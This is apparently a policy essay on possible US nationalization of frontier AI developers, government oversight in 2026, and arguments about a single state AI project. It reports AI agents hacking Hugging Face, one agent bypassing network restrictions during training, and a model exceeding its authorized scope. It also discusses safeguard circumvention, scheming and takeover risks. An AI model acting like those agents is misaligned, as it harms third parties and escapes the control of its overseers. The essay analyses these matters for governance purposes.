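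She thinks the comparison is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, though most Americans are uncomfortable with this and some members of Congress have tried to limit it. A takeover would carry the same danger, because control of frontier AI would pass from a chief executive to the president unless Congress set up some other arrangement.

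The railroads are a better guide to how the US government takes over a working private industry. In late 1917 freight cars jammed the lines to the eastern ports and coal ran short. The companies couldn't fix this themselves, partly because antitrust law discouraged them from pooling their trains. President Wilson took control of the railroads under a 1916 law that let him seize transport systems in wartime. Congress set the terms three months later. Each company would get its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and the government had to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty.

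The unions wanted to make public ownership permanent, but Congress refused, and the companies got their railroads back after 26 months. The government had lost more than $1 billion. While it was in control, officials could send trains over any line, regardless of who owned it. A government that commandeered data centers would allocate chips in a similar way. The payment formula, based on three years of past income, would be much harder to copy. It was a fair guide to the value of a railroad, but it would badly undervalue a company growing as quickly as Anthropic.

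Comsat shows how Congress can create a single national company without seizing anyone's property. AT&T launched its Telstar satellite in July 1962, and many people expected it to dominate the business. Seven weeks later, President Kennedy signed a law that gave American satellite links to Comsat, a new private company. Telephone and telegraph companies bought half of its shares and the public bought the other half, for $200 million in total. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. Several senators had filibustered the bill because they thought it gave away a public asset, and the Senate voted to end a filibuster for the first time since 1927.

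When Congress created Comsat, AT&T lost an opportunity, but the satellite business hardly existed yet, so there was little to compensate it for. Frontier AI is already a substantial business. Congress could still create a similar company for part of the work, such as a shared secure data center, and invite the developers to invest. Replacing OpenAI and Anthropic with a single company would require their consent or very large compensation.

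### What an emergency would change

The steel case shows that an emergency doesn't by itself give the president the power to seize companies, since Truman lost in the middle of a war. But an emergency can persuade Congress to give him that power, and Congress can move fast. It authorized military force three days after the September 11 attacks. If Congress authorized takeovers after an AI disaster, the president's power would fall in Jackson's strongest category. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, according to the Cairo Review.

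Judges also become more cautious in wartime. In April, Anthropic asked the Washington appeals court to suspend its exclusion. The judges refused, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing the military's AI supply from a courtroom during a conflict. They ruled on the case itself five months later. If AI were improving as quickly as Aschenbrenner expects, a government that eventually lost in court might already have what it wanted.

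The government would still have to pay compensation, but it could settle the debt later, as it did with the railroads. A frightened Congress might accept a debt of several trillion dollars. The price and the lack of a seizure law are therefore serious obstacles today, but both could stop being obstacles within weeks. The First Amendment and due process claims that Anthropic won in California would probably remain obstacles for longer, because Congress can't repeal the constitutional rights behind them. Those rights would protect a company more reliably from punishment for its opinions than from a law that applied to every frontier developer.

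The president could commandeer computing power without a new law if the Defense Production Act were still in force and the courts accepted a broad reading of the act's allocation power. The government would need officials who knew which chips to take, how to run them securely and what to train on them, and it would have to borrow most of these people from the companies that owned the chips.

Of the obstacles to a takeover, an emergency would do least to remove the need for researchers' cooperation. The government can seize a data center, but it can't easily make researchers think hard, and American law generally lets them quit. Many of the Manhattan Project's best physicists had fled Europe and joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb. AI researchers might also join a government project if they believed that the danger was real and that the government would handle it well.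 If they thought that the government was the danger, many would leave, and the seized laboratories could no longer build the next model.

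## How much control governments already have

The US government has used little of its legal power over frontier AI. As of early December 2026, it held no known stake in a frontier developer, and companies still chose what to train. Officials learned about new models mostly because the companies agreed to tell them. The government's most forceful act came in June, when it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models for 18 days.

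The government made announcements much more often after June, but many of them only created a task force or recorded a promise, so a list of its actions by date doesn't show how much control it has gained. More useful measures are what the government can find out, what it owns, whose access to a model it can cut off, and whether it decides what developers work on.

### What officials get to see

No federal law requires developers to show a new model to the government before releasing it. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary system. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the National Security Agency, the Defense Department and several other bodies had until August 1 to design that system and a classified process for benchmarking models.

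The system could become compulsory later. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), thinks it could be the basis for more substantial federal oversight. A critic whose comments appear in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* calls it the infrastructure for licensing models. He objects most to the secrecy. Few laboratory employees have security clearances, so if the thresholds for review are classified, researchers may not know whether the order covers the model they are training. He also asks what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer.

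Governments with early access to a model could use the time to fix weaknesses in government networks before hackers got access to it. That would be a good enough reason to want early access, even though governments probably couldn't do much to the model itself.

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the June order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a shift toward a more "custodial" stance. Trump had started his term by ordering officials to scrap President Biden's rules on advanced AI. But Klare notes that speeding up AI adoption is also a stated aim of both documents.

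The next step was also voluntary. On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team to monitor them, an independent audit, and board oversight. The accord leaves room for federal legislation later. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning nobody can enforce it in court.

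On December 3 the administration met the six companies and announced some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls.
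- By the same day, each "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The auditors will therefore start work about a month before the standards have to exist. Financial audits are useful because the law specifies what auditors must check and punishes companies that lie to them. Under the accord, the company writes the standards, hires the auditor and reviews its own compliance. The audits could still help, since an auditor may notice something the staff missed, and a board that has read a bad report can't say it didn't know. But none of the four layers puts a government official inside the company. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the accord as a path to self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

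### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to follow up on the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) reports that the group won't do AI research of its own.

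The White House released few details about the group, but the press has reported on its charter. According to Hindustan Times, the members include Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth, and David Sacks takes part from outside the government. The group will study risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, as well as biological threats. It must report to Trump within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027. The report must also cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the harm that too much regulation could do.

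Under the most important item in the charter, the group will consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. It will also look for ways to improve the government's response to these incidents under powers that agencies already have (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). Changes under existing powers could take effect sooner because they wouldn't need a vote in Congress.

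Clayton seems to favor some compulsion. In a television interview on October 17, he said that people want to know the government is "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He gave an example from the summer, when Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. The government "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organizations and prevent a repeat. Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting. He also said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and that it can't excuse itself by saying an AI agent acted on its own.

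This resembles the informal influence Seth Herd described, except that Clayton talked about it on television. He didn't mention a legal order, and Anthropic had good reason to cooperate anyway because its own agents had caused the problem. The episode is better evidence that companies listen to officials after an embarrassing incident than that officials can tell them what to build.

The task force hasn't yet produced its report, and its known results are modest. The December meeting added dates to promises the companies had already made. Attendees also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

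The Justice Department set up its own task force under an October 13 memorandum and announced it on November 5. The task force will coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI, advise on new laws, and be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Federal prosecutors may have to notify it before they open a case or file charges, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche says in the press release, quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), that American innovators will continue to power AI development. This is mostly a plan to protect AI companies and punish people who misuse their products, and it gives the government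 no new power over how developers train models.

Clayton may also let the industry create a self-regulatory organization to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows the idea from finance, where FINRA, a private body, writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. FINRA works because the law requires most brokers to join it and the SEC must approve its rules. An AI version without similar legal backing couldn't do much to a company that left. Democrats have made a similar complaint about the whole task force. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Her party has since won control of both houses.

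The European Union has a stronger legal right to information about American models than the US federal government does. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells a model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks if the model's training passes a set amount of compute. It must also test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. These powers don't let the Commission choose what anyone trains, and they apply only to models on the European market, but they are compulsory and permanent, unlike the American system. The nearest American equivalents are state laws, such as California's, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents.

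### Shares with and without votes

The US government has bought stakes in dozens of companies since 2025, but a stake only helps it steer a company if the terms let it vote on or veto decisions. For example, the government owns almost 10% of Intel but has no seat on the board, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at a fixed price, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. The deal therefore discourages Intel from selling the factories but otherwise leaves the board in charge.

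The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the government more control. The company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, change its name or close certain plants. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told its chief executive that Trump would use his veto.

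| Stake | Status | What the government could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, almost 10% | Bought in August 2025 | Very little; it votes with the board on most matters |
| U.S. Steel, one golden share | Granted in June 2025 | It can veto certain named decisions |
| Nvidia, size unknown | Floated by Trump in late 2026 | Depends on terms that nobody has proposed |
| Leading AI companies, 5% each | Floated by Sam Altman | Nothing by itself, even if the shares carry votes |
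| Largest AI companies, 50% each | Bill announced by Bernie Sanders in June 2026 | It would have votes and board seats, and could block decisions |

Altman's proposed 5% stake would mostly be a way to share money. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, so the government couldn't choose even one of them with 5% of the ordinary votes. Of the proposals in the table, only Sanders's would give the state real power over a frontier developer.

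State ownership of AI developers is still only being discussed. The discussion suggests what politicians will accept, since a socialist senator, a Republican president and the head of OpenAI have all spoken in favor of some public stake. But they disagree about its purpose. Altman's idea would give the public a share of the profits and leave the companies in charge, while Sanders wants the public to have a say in how the companies behave. A bill that satisfied all three would probably give the public shares with little voting power.

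### The 18 days without Fable 5

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June because of a US government order, but it went further than the order required by blocking Americans too, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes. The Commerce Department issued the order on June 12, only a few days after Anthropic had released Fable 5 to everyone. The company had given the more powerful Mythos 5 only to selected partners. In a statement quoted in The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said the ban covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

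The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from doing certain hacking tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic said it hadn't received detailed written evidence. A US official confirmed the order, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, which calls it the first known time the US has used export controls in this way. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

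On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduces Anthropic's announcement. Lutnick also confirmed the change (Bove, 2026). On July 1 Anthropic began to restore Fable 5 on its own platforms, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

The export order came ten days after the executive order that had made early access voluntary. So officials were willing to compel a frontier developer almost as soon as one of its models worried them, and they didn't need a new law. They used an export rule because they already had one, and the order covered only foreigners because that fitted the Commerce Department's powers. But the alleged problem was that anyone could get around the model's safeguards, and an American hacker could have done so as easily as a foreign one.

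The ban on foreign employees also follows from export law, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country. A longer ban would have hurt Anthropic badly, because many AI researchers were born abroad. It could also have stopped some of the people best able to fix the safeguards from working on them.

The restriction has ended, but the government still has the power to impose it. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a single company to get an export license just by sending it a letter, as it did for some of Nvidia's chips in April 2025. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted these decisions from most of the rules that normally let companies challenge a federal agency in court.

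Anthropic might still have had a legal case against the controls. The Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet was not normally an export of the software, and a court could have decided that the same applied to a chatbot. The government lifted the controls before any court ruled on this, so the next company to receive such a letter won't know whether it has to obey.

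In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a permanent rule requiring companies to get a license before sending the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. The rule would have controlled exports of the weights, whereas the later Fable 5 order controlled who could use a model that stayed on American servers.

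No general federal rule stops foreigners from using American frontier models. The companies themselves set most of the lasting restrictions. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are mostly Chinese-owned, wherever they are.

### Does the Genesis Mission build frontier models?

The largest federal AI program that gives the government some control over research is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one platform, train "scientific foundation models" on the data, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

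The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, quantum computing and critical materials. The department had 270 days, ending in August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The order provides no money itself and depends on what Congress has already provided or may provide later.

A scientific foundation model learns from measurements and simulations, and might predict how a new alloy behaves or how plasma moves in a fusion reactor. Even the best such model could lack general abilities like writing an email. None of the order's deadlines is for a general-purpose model that competes with GPT or Claude. The Genesis Mission uses companies' frontier models instead of building its own. In December 2025, the Energy Department announced agreements on the mission with 24 organizations, including Anthropic,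 Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The national laboratories could give the US government some of what it would need to build a frontier model. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia and Oracle would help build at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. That many chips could train a model far larger than GPT-4 in a few months. But the leading companies have moved well beyond GPT-4, and physicists and chemists are waiting to use the machine. A president who wanted a state project would find secure sites and experienced staff at the laboratories, but would have to change the laboratories' purpose and hire people who know how to train frontier models.

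The government also influences research as a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security. For Anthropic, that would have been about 1% of its revenue in one quarter of 2026. An executive order from the same month told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, so a company that wants federal customers has a reason to change how its model answers political questions. But it can sell the government a separate version, or give up the sale, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

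### How Beijing steers without owning

China's leading developers are also mostly private. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its early models, and Alibaba and ByteDance are large commercial companies. But the Chinese government has more ways to influence them than the US government has to influence American companies.

The Chinese government has power over which chatbots are released to the public. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer one to the Chinese public has had to assess its security and register it with the internet regulator, which had registered 346 services by March 2025. The official testing standard calls for asking the model at least 2,000 questions, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those it should not answer, many of which are about politics. The United States has no equivalent power. But the Chinese rules mostly concern what a chatbot says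 in public, and a company can train a model for research, or use it internally, without registering it.

The Chinese state also holds small stakes with special rights. In 2021, a fund linked to the regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. The US government owns 10% of Intel but has no director on its board.

Chinese officials have influenced which chips AI companies use and where their staff travel. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. A regulator also told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for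 training and used Huawei's to run the model.

The DeepSeek episode shows that this influence is strong but limited. Officials could push a private company into a poor technical choice that delayed its model. But the company itself had decided to build the model, and it could drop the officials' choice when it didn't work.

China's frontier developers are not government-led so far, since the state doesn't decide what they build or when, though they are closer to it than American developers. In its main AI plan, published in August 2025, the government tells industries and public services to adopt AI widely by 2027 and 2030, but it doesn't order anyone to build AGI. The state firmly controls the public use of AI and has growing control over chips, but it has much less say over what DeepSeek's researchers try next. It may have more control than is visible, because the public can't see how often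 party officials make requests in private.

This arrangement also complicates the argument that the United States needs a state project to match China's. Beijing has so far relied on private developers too. If it saw Washington merge the American laboratories, it could merge its own more quickly, because it already has people inside the companies and faces no independent courts.

The clearest cases of government-led AI development are in India and the Gulf states, though none of their models is at the frontier. In 2025 India's government chose the startup Sarvam AI to build a national language model and lent it about 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips for six months. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain outright, and in Abu Dhabi a government research institute builds the Falcon models. These governments are trying to catch up, and none has a leading private AI company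 that it could leave to do the work.

### Which forecast fits so far?

The table summarizes what the US government had done by early December 2026. The last column gives the forecast that each row fits best.

| Kind of control | In force | Voluntary | Only proposed | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | No federal duty to share tests of new models | Early access; audits under the accord | Compulsory incident reports | Private development, with signs of gradual control |
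| Ownership | Stakes in Intel and others, none in a frontier developer | None | Altman's 5%; a stake in Nvidia; Sanders's 50% | Private development |
| Release and foreign access | Export powers, used once against a model and then withdrawn | Companies' own bans on Chinese customers | A veto over releases | Gradual control |
| Direction of research | Contracts; the Genesis Mission for science | Companies' help with the Genesis Mission | A state AGI project | Private development |

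The forecast that private development will continue therefore has the best record so far. That record is limited evidence, because any forecast that things will stay roughly the same looks good until they change. It does support Maxwell Tabarrok's claim that a government can get military value from AI as a customer. It gives less support to the idea that officials will leave the best models alone, which they did not do in June.

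The gradual forecast comes second. In 2024, Cheng and Katzke expected government involvement to grow over two to five years, so their period has only recently begun. Their best evidence is the Fable 5 order, which affected who could use a model and who could work on it. A government with real control would make both decisions. The order wouldn't count under a strict test that includes only lasting powers written specifically for frontier AI, but that test would leave out an important fact, which is that the Commerce Department could send the same letter again at any time. Their forecast would look much stronger if incident reporting became compulsory and Congress added a veto over releases.

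The order of events fits their forecast less well. They expected light measures to lead to heavier ones. Instead, the US government dropped Biden's mandatory reporting requirement, then went from voluntary access to an export ban and back within a month. The average level of control may still be rising, but two years of evidence isn't enough to tell.

Aschenbrenner's forecast fits worst, though he gave the government until 2028, so it could still come true. He was right that hacking would worry Washington, and the White House now has a task force led by an intelligence chief. But he expected worried officials to start a government AI project, and they have instead asked six companies to hire auditors.

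No established expert survey or forecasting panel appears to have published a probability that the United States will nationalize a frontier developer, so the ranking above is a judgment that can't be checked against an outside estimate. Asking forecasters separately about majority ownership, a power to veto releases, and government orders to train a particular model would be more useful than asking a single question about "nationalization," because someone could reasonably think the veto likely by 2030 and the other two very unlikely.

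## Whether one state project would be safer than several companies

People who want a single national project usually hope it would race less and guard its models better than companies do. Davidson and Hadshar examined these hopes in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which Forethought published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They lean very tentatively against merging the Western projects, and they think nobody should be confident that a merger would be good.

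They use "centralization" to mean that only one project does pre-training, the long first stage of training in which a model acquires most of its abilities. The government could do this by merging all the existing projects or by closing all but the leading one. It would have to be heavily involved, but it might not own the result. "Western" mostly means American here, because they expect AGI to arrive before serious developers can appear outside the United States and China.

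A law that lets a regulator block dangerous training runs doesn't count as centralization under this definition. One reader of the note objected that a regulator who decides who may train what, and when, has effectively centralized the field. That is a fair point about racing, because such a regulator could slow everyone down at once, but the regulator still wouldn't have superhuman AI of its own. So Davidson and Hadshar are mostly comparing one project with several well-regulated ones, which favors the companies because the United States doesn't yet have such regulation.

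| Effect of a merger | Direction | How sure Davidson and Hadshar are |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Less | Fairly sure of the direction, unsure of the size |
| Racing with China | Probably more | Very unsure |
| Theft of model weights | Harder to carry out, but more tempting | Unsure of the net effect |
| Power concentration | More | Fairly sure of the direction; the size depends on the project's design |

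### Racing between Western developers

A merger would leave no Western rivals to race, but Davidson and Hadshar think the gain might be small. Teams inside a large project can race each other, and a regulator could reduce racing between companies without merging them. A merger would also end whatever pressure companies feel to look safer than their competitors.

The best reply came from a reader who compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous AIs. The reader argued that one dangerous AI could do more harm than a safe one could prevent, because killing or extorting people is easier than protecting them, so the world should draw as few balls as possible. The reader's example was a 5% risk per draw. If the risks were independent, three projects would have a 14% chance of at least one disaster, and six would have a 26% chance, even if none of them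 rushed.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that projects succeed or fail independently. Developers train similar models in similar ways, so they might all succeed or fail together, in which case six projects would be little riskier than one. A single project could also draw from the urn many times, once for each new model it trains.

Davidson replied that one good project could save the rest by finding a reliable way to align AI, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI systems scheme against their developers. He thought such evidence would be meaningfully less likely if only one of the top five laboratories, chosen at random, stayed open. The reader doubted that companies would share a valuable discovery with their competitors. In 2025 the reader added that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including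 the reader, had switched to them anyway because they were more capable.

Both sides seem to have shifted a little after this exchange. In a later comment, apparently his, Davidson said he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects would probably be better than one, but he thought two would probably be better than six. The market may already be moving toward fewer projects. According to the note, rising training costs push in that direction, though not necessarily to a single project, because two developers can both survive if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it.

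### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. In September, after an agent bypassed network restrictions during training, the company promised a much wider pause, covering most work in which its most capable models use tools. Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

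In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

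These events support part of what Davidson said. Alarming evidence changed what companies did without a law forcing them to stop, and one company's promise led a rival to match it. But the events also support the case for fewer draws from the urn. OpenAI's first pause came only after its agents had harmed another company. The pauses were short, and each bound only the company that announced it. Amodei could commit Anthropic to accepting evaluators, but he had to ask for coordination on pace, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

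None of this is evidence that a government would have done better, because no state project exists to compare with OpenAI. A state project that trained similar agents might have tested them more carefully, or it might have had the same accident and classified it. Hugging Face was free to tell the public about the attack, but a victim that depended on government contracts might have kept quiet.

States have a mixed record with other dangerous technologies. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors since the 1950s and says it has never had a reactor accident. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, which killed more than 60 people, and for more than a decade officials blamed contaminated meat. The Navy's example shows that a government can be very careful for decades, but its engineers understood their reactors far better than anyone yet understands frontier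 AI.

### Would one project lengthen the lead over China?

Davidson and Hadshar think the size of the American lead matters most for the race with China. A single project might extend that lead by pooling the chips of all the American companies, and then have time to slow down at the most dangerous stage.

But China could merge its own laboratories in response, or try to slow the United States, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. And if the US government had told the public that it needed the project to beat China, stopping would be politically hard, however large the American lead.

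John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought the note had missed the most important consideration, that centralization would massively slow AI progress. He gave the example of nuclear fusion. He argued that many groups worked on different designs in the 1960s and learned quickly, until supporters of one type of very large machine won most of the government money and progress became very slow. Another reader answered that fusion needed better magnets, materials and electronics, and that the lack of them would have delayed it however the research was organized.

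Safety advocates want researchers to have more time to learn how to control AI, and they want the United States to keep its lead. If Wentworth is right, a merger would give researchers more time but shrink the American lead, unless China slowed down too. Some critics of the note welcome the delay. One of its authors called that position reasonable but didn't favor slowing AI down through bureaucracy, because it also makes people worse at safety work. A more deliberate delay seems better. If researchers at a single project saw signs that a model was scheming, they could stop and investigate without losing ground to a domestic competitor.

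### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the usual reasons for racing China to superintelligence but argue that those same reasons make the race a mistake. They start from two assumptions that the case for a race requires: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

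On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a mortal threat. It might attack the data centers before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China hasn't realized what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
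- The project stays secret. But it would need so much power, construction and equipment that China would probably notice.
- China thinks it can win. But then the race is close, and the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

If China can steal the project's work, it can keep up, and the project will have gained little. Good security could prevent the theft, but it would give China more reason to attack.

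The United States could also lose control of the AI. Superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage only if it arrived in a sudden leap, because a rival could match slower progress. But a sudden leap would leave researchers very little time to develop ways to control it, and a race would leave them even less. If they did learn to control it, the few people in command would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. That would make it much easier for them to stage a coup and end the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

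Two other papers develop parts of this argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could push countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman use a simple game between two countries to explain why restraint is possible. If both hold back, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it expects the other to race. They call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

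With these numbers, a country needs surprisingly little trust in the other side for holding back to be worthwhile. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%, so inspections could miss a great deal and still be good enough.

But the conclusion depends almost entirely on the 2 points for a country that races alone. If that were worth 9 points, each side would need to be at least 50% sure that the other wouldn't race. Above 10 points, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough. The game can't settle what the figure should be. Aschenbrenner would put it very high, since he thinks the winner could protect democracy worldwide. Katzke and Futerman put it low because they expect the winner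 to face war, an uncontrolled AI or a coup.

They also think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary civilian AI, though they consider a treaty on all AI hopeless. That distinction looks weaker in 2026. American companies train their most capable models to sell to businesses and use the same models to speed up AI research, so there is no separate weapons program for an inspector to look for.

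*The Manhattan Trap* argues against racing, and its argument applies to companies as well. If Beijing believed that OpenAI was about to build something that could disarm China, OpenAI's private ownership would do little to reassure it. A single state project that opened its data centers to foreign inspectors might frighten China less than several companies that didn't. The paper's argument is therefore a strong objection to the project that the U.S.-China Commission recommended to Congress, which was explicitly a race, but a weaker objection to a state project meant to slow development.

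### One vault or several?

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the intelligence agencies. But Davidson and Hadshar doubt that it would lose fewer secrets overall, because it would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. It could also have more people and buildings to protect. If three laboratories with 100 employees each became a project with 1,000, spies would have more than three times as many people to bribe or blackmail.

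Critics replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, since a thief needs only one copy of a comparable model. One reader gave the example of an attacker with a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If the attacker had to divide the effort among three projects, the chance of theft from each might fall to 33%, but the chance of at least one theft would be 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance of theft from each would have to fall to about 21%.

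Davidson and Hadshar don't dispute that a single project would probably have better security. One of them replied that several projects might still be secure enough, and expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth level of RAND's security scale, and perhaps the fifth. That would be much better than current defenses, but the government hasn't offered to do it.

Another critic thought the authors were confusing the effects of a merger with those of faster progress. The critic argued that a model of a given ability is worth the same to a thief whoever built it, so better security should mean fewer thefts. The authors replied that merging the American laboratories would itself lead the Chinese government to conclude that AGI mattered more than anything else and that the United States meant to use it to dominate. This is plausible, but the merger would matter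 less if the Chinese government had already reached that conclusion.

The critics are more persuasive if the thief is a criminal gang or a small state, which better defenses could keep out. China has more skill and a stronger motive, so a merger would do less to stop it. A single project would therefore probably do more to keep dangerous models from spreading widely than to protect the lead over China.

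### Who would check the project?

Davidson and Hadshar base their verdict mostly on power concentration. Competition between companies limits each one's power without anyone having to enforce it. A single project would need rules that forced it to share access and submit to oversight, and the people who wrote those rules could drop them. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop the project from ignoring its safeguards once it had enormous power, and they hadn't seen a plan with a good answer.

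Competition isn't a perfect check either. The note concedes in a footnote that a chief executive in a fierce race has a good excuse to skip the controls that would expose a secret loyalty in a model. If AI research speeds up enough, one company may also get so far ahead that its competitors can no longer check it. Davidson and Hadshar think regulators could prevent this, for example by making the leader sell older models to its rivals. That requires a government that acts quickly and well, as a good state project would.

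The deepest objection is that who controls AI matters only if humans control it. One reader didn't want the Defense Department or any company to decide humanity's future, but would prefer almost any group of people to an AI. An author replied that a human dictatorship wouldn't obviously be better than an AI one, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. The two of them put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% should worry less about coups and more about racing, but still might not want a merger, because it might make the race with China worse.

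Much would also depend on who was president. One reader thought a project under Trump would be an obvious mistake, because he would appoint someone who didn't understand the dangers. Davidson and Hadshar say the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements, so they prefer work that helps in both cases.

### Does a state project have to be secret?

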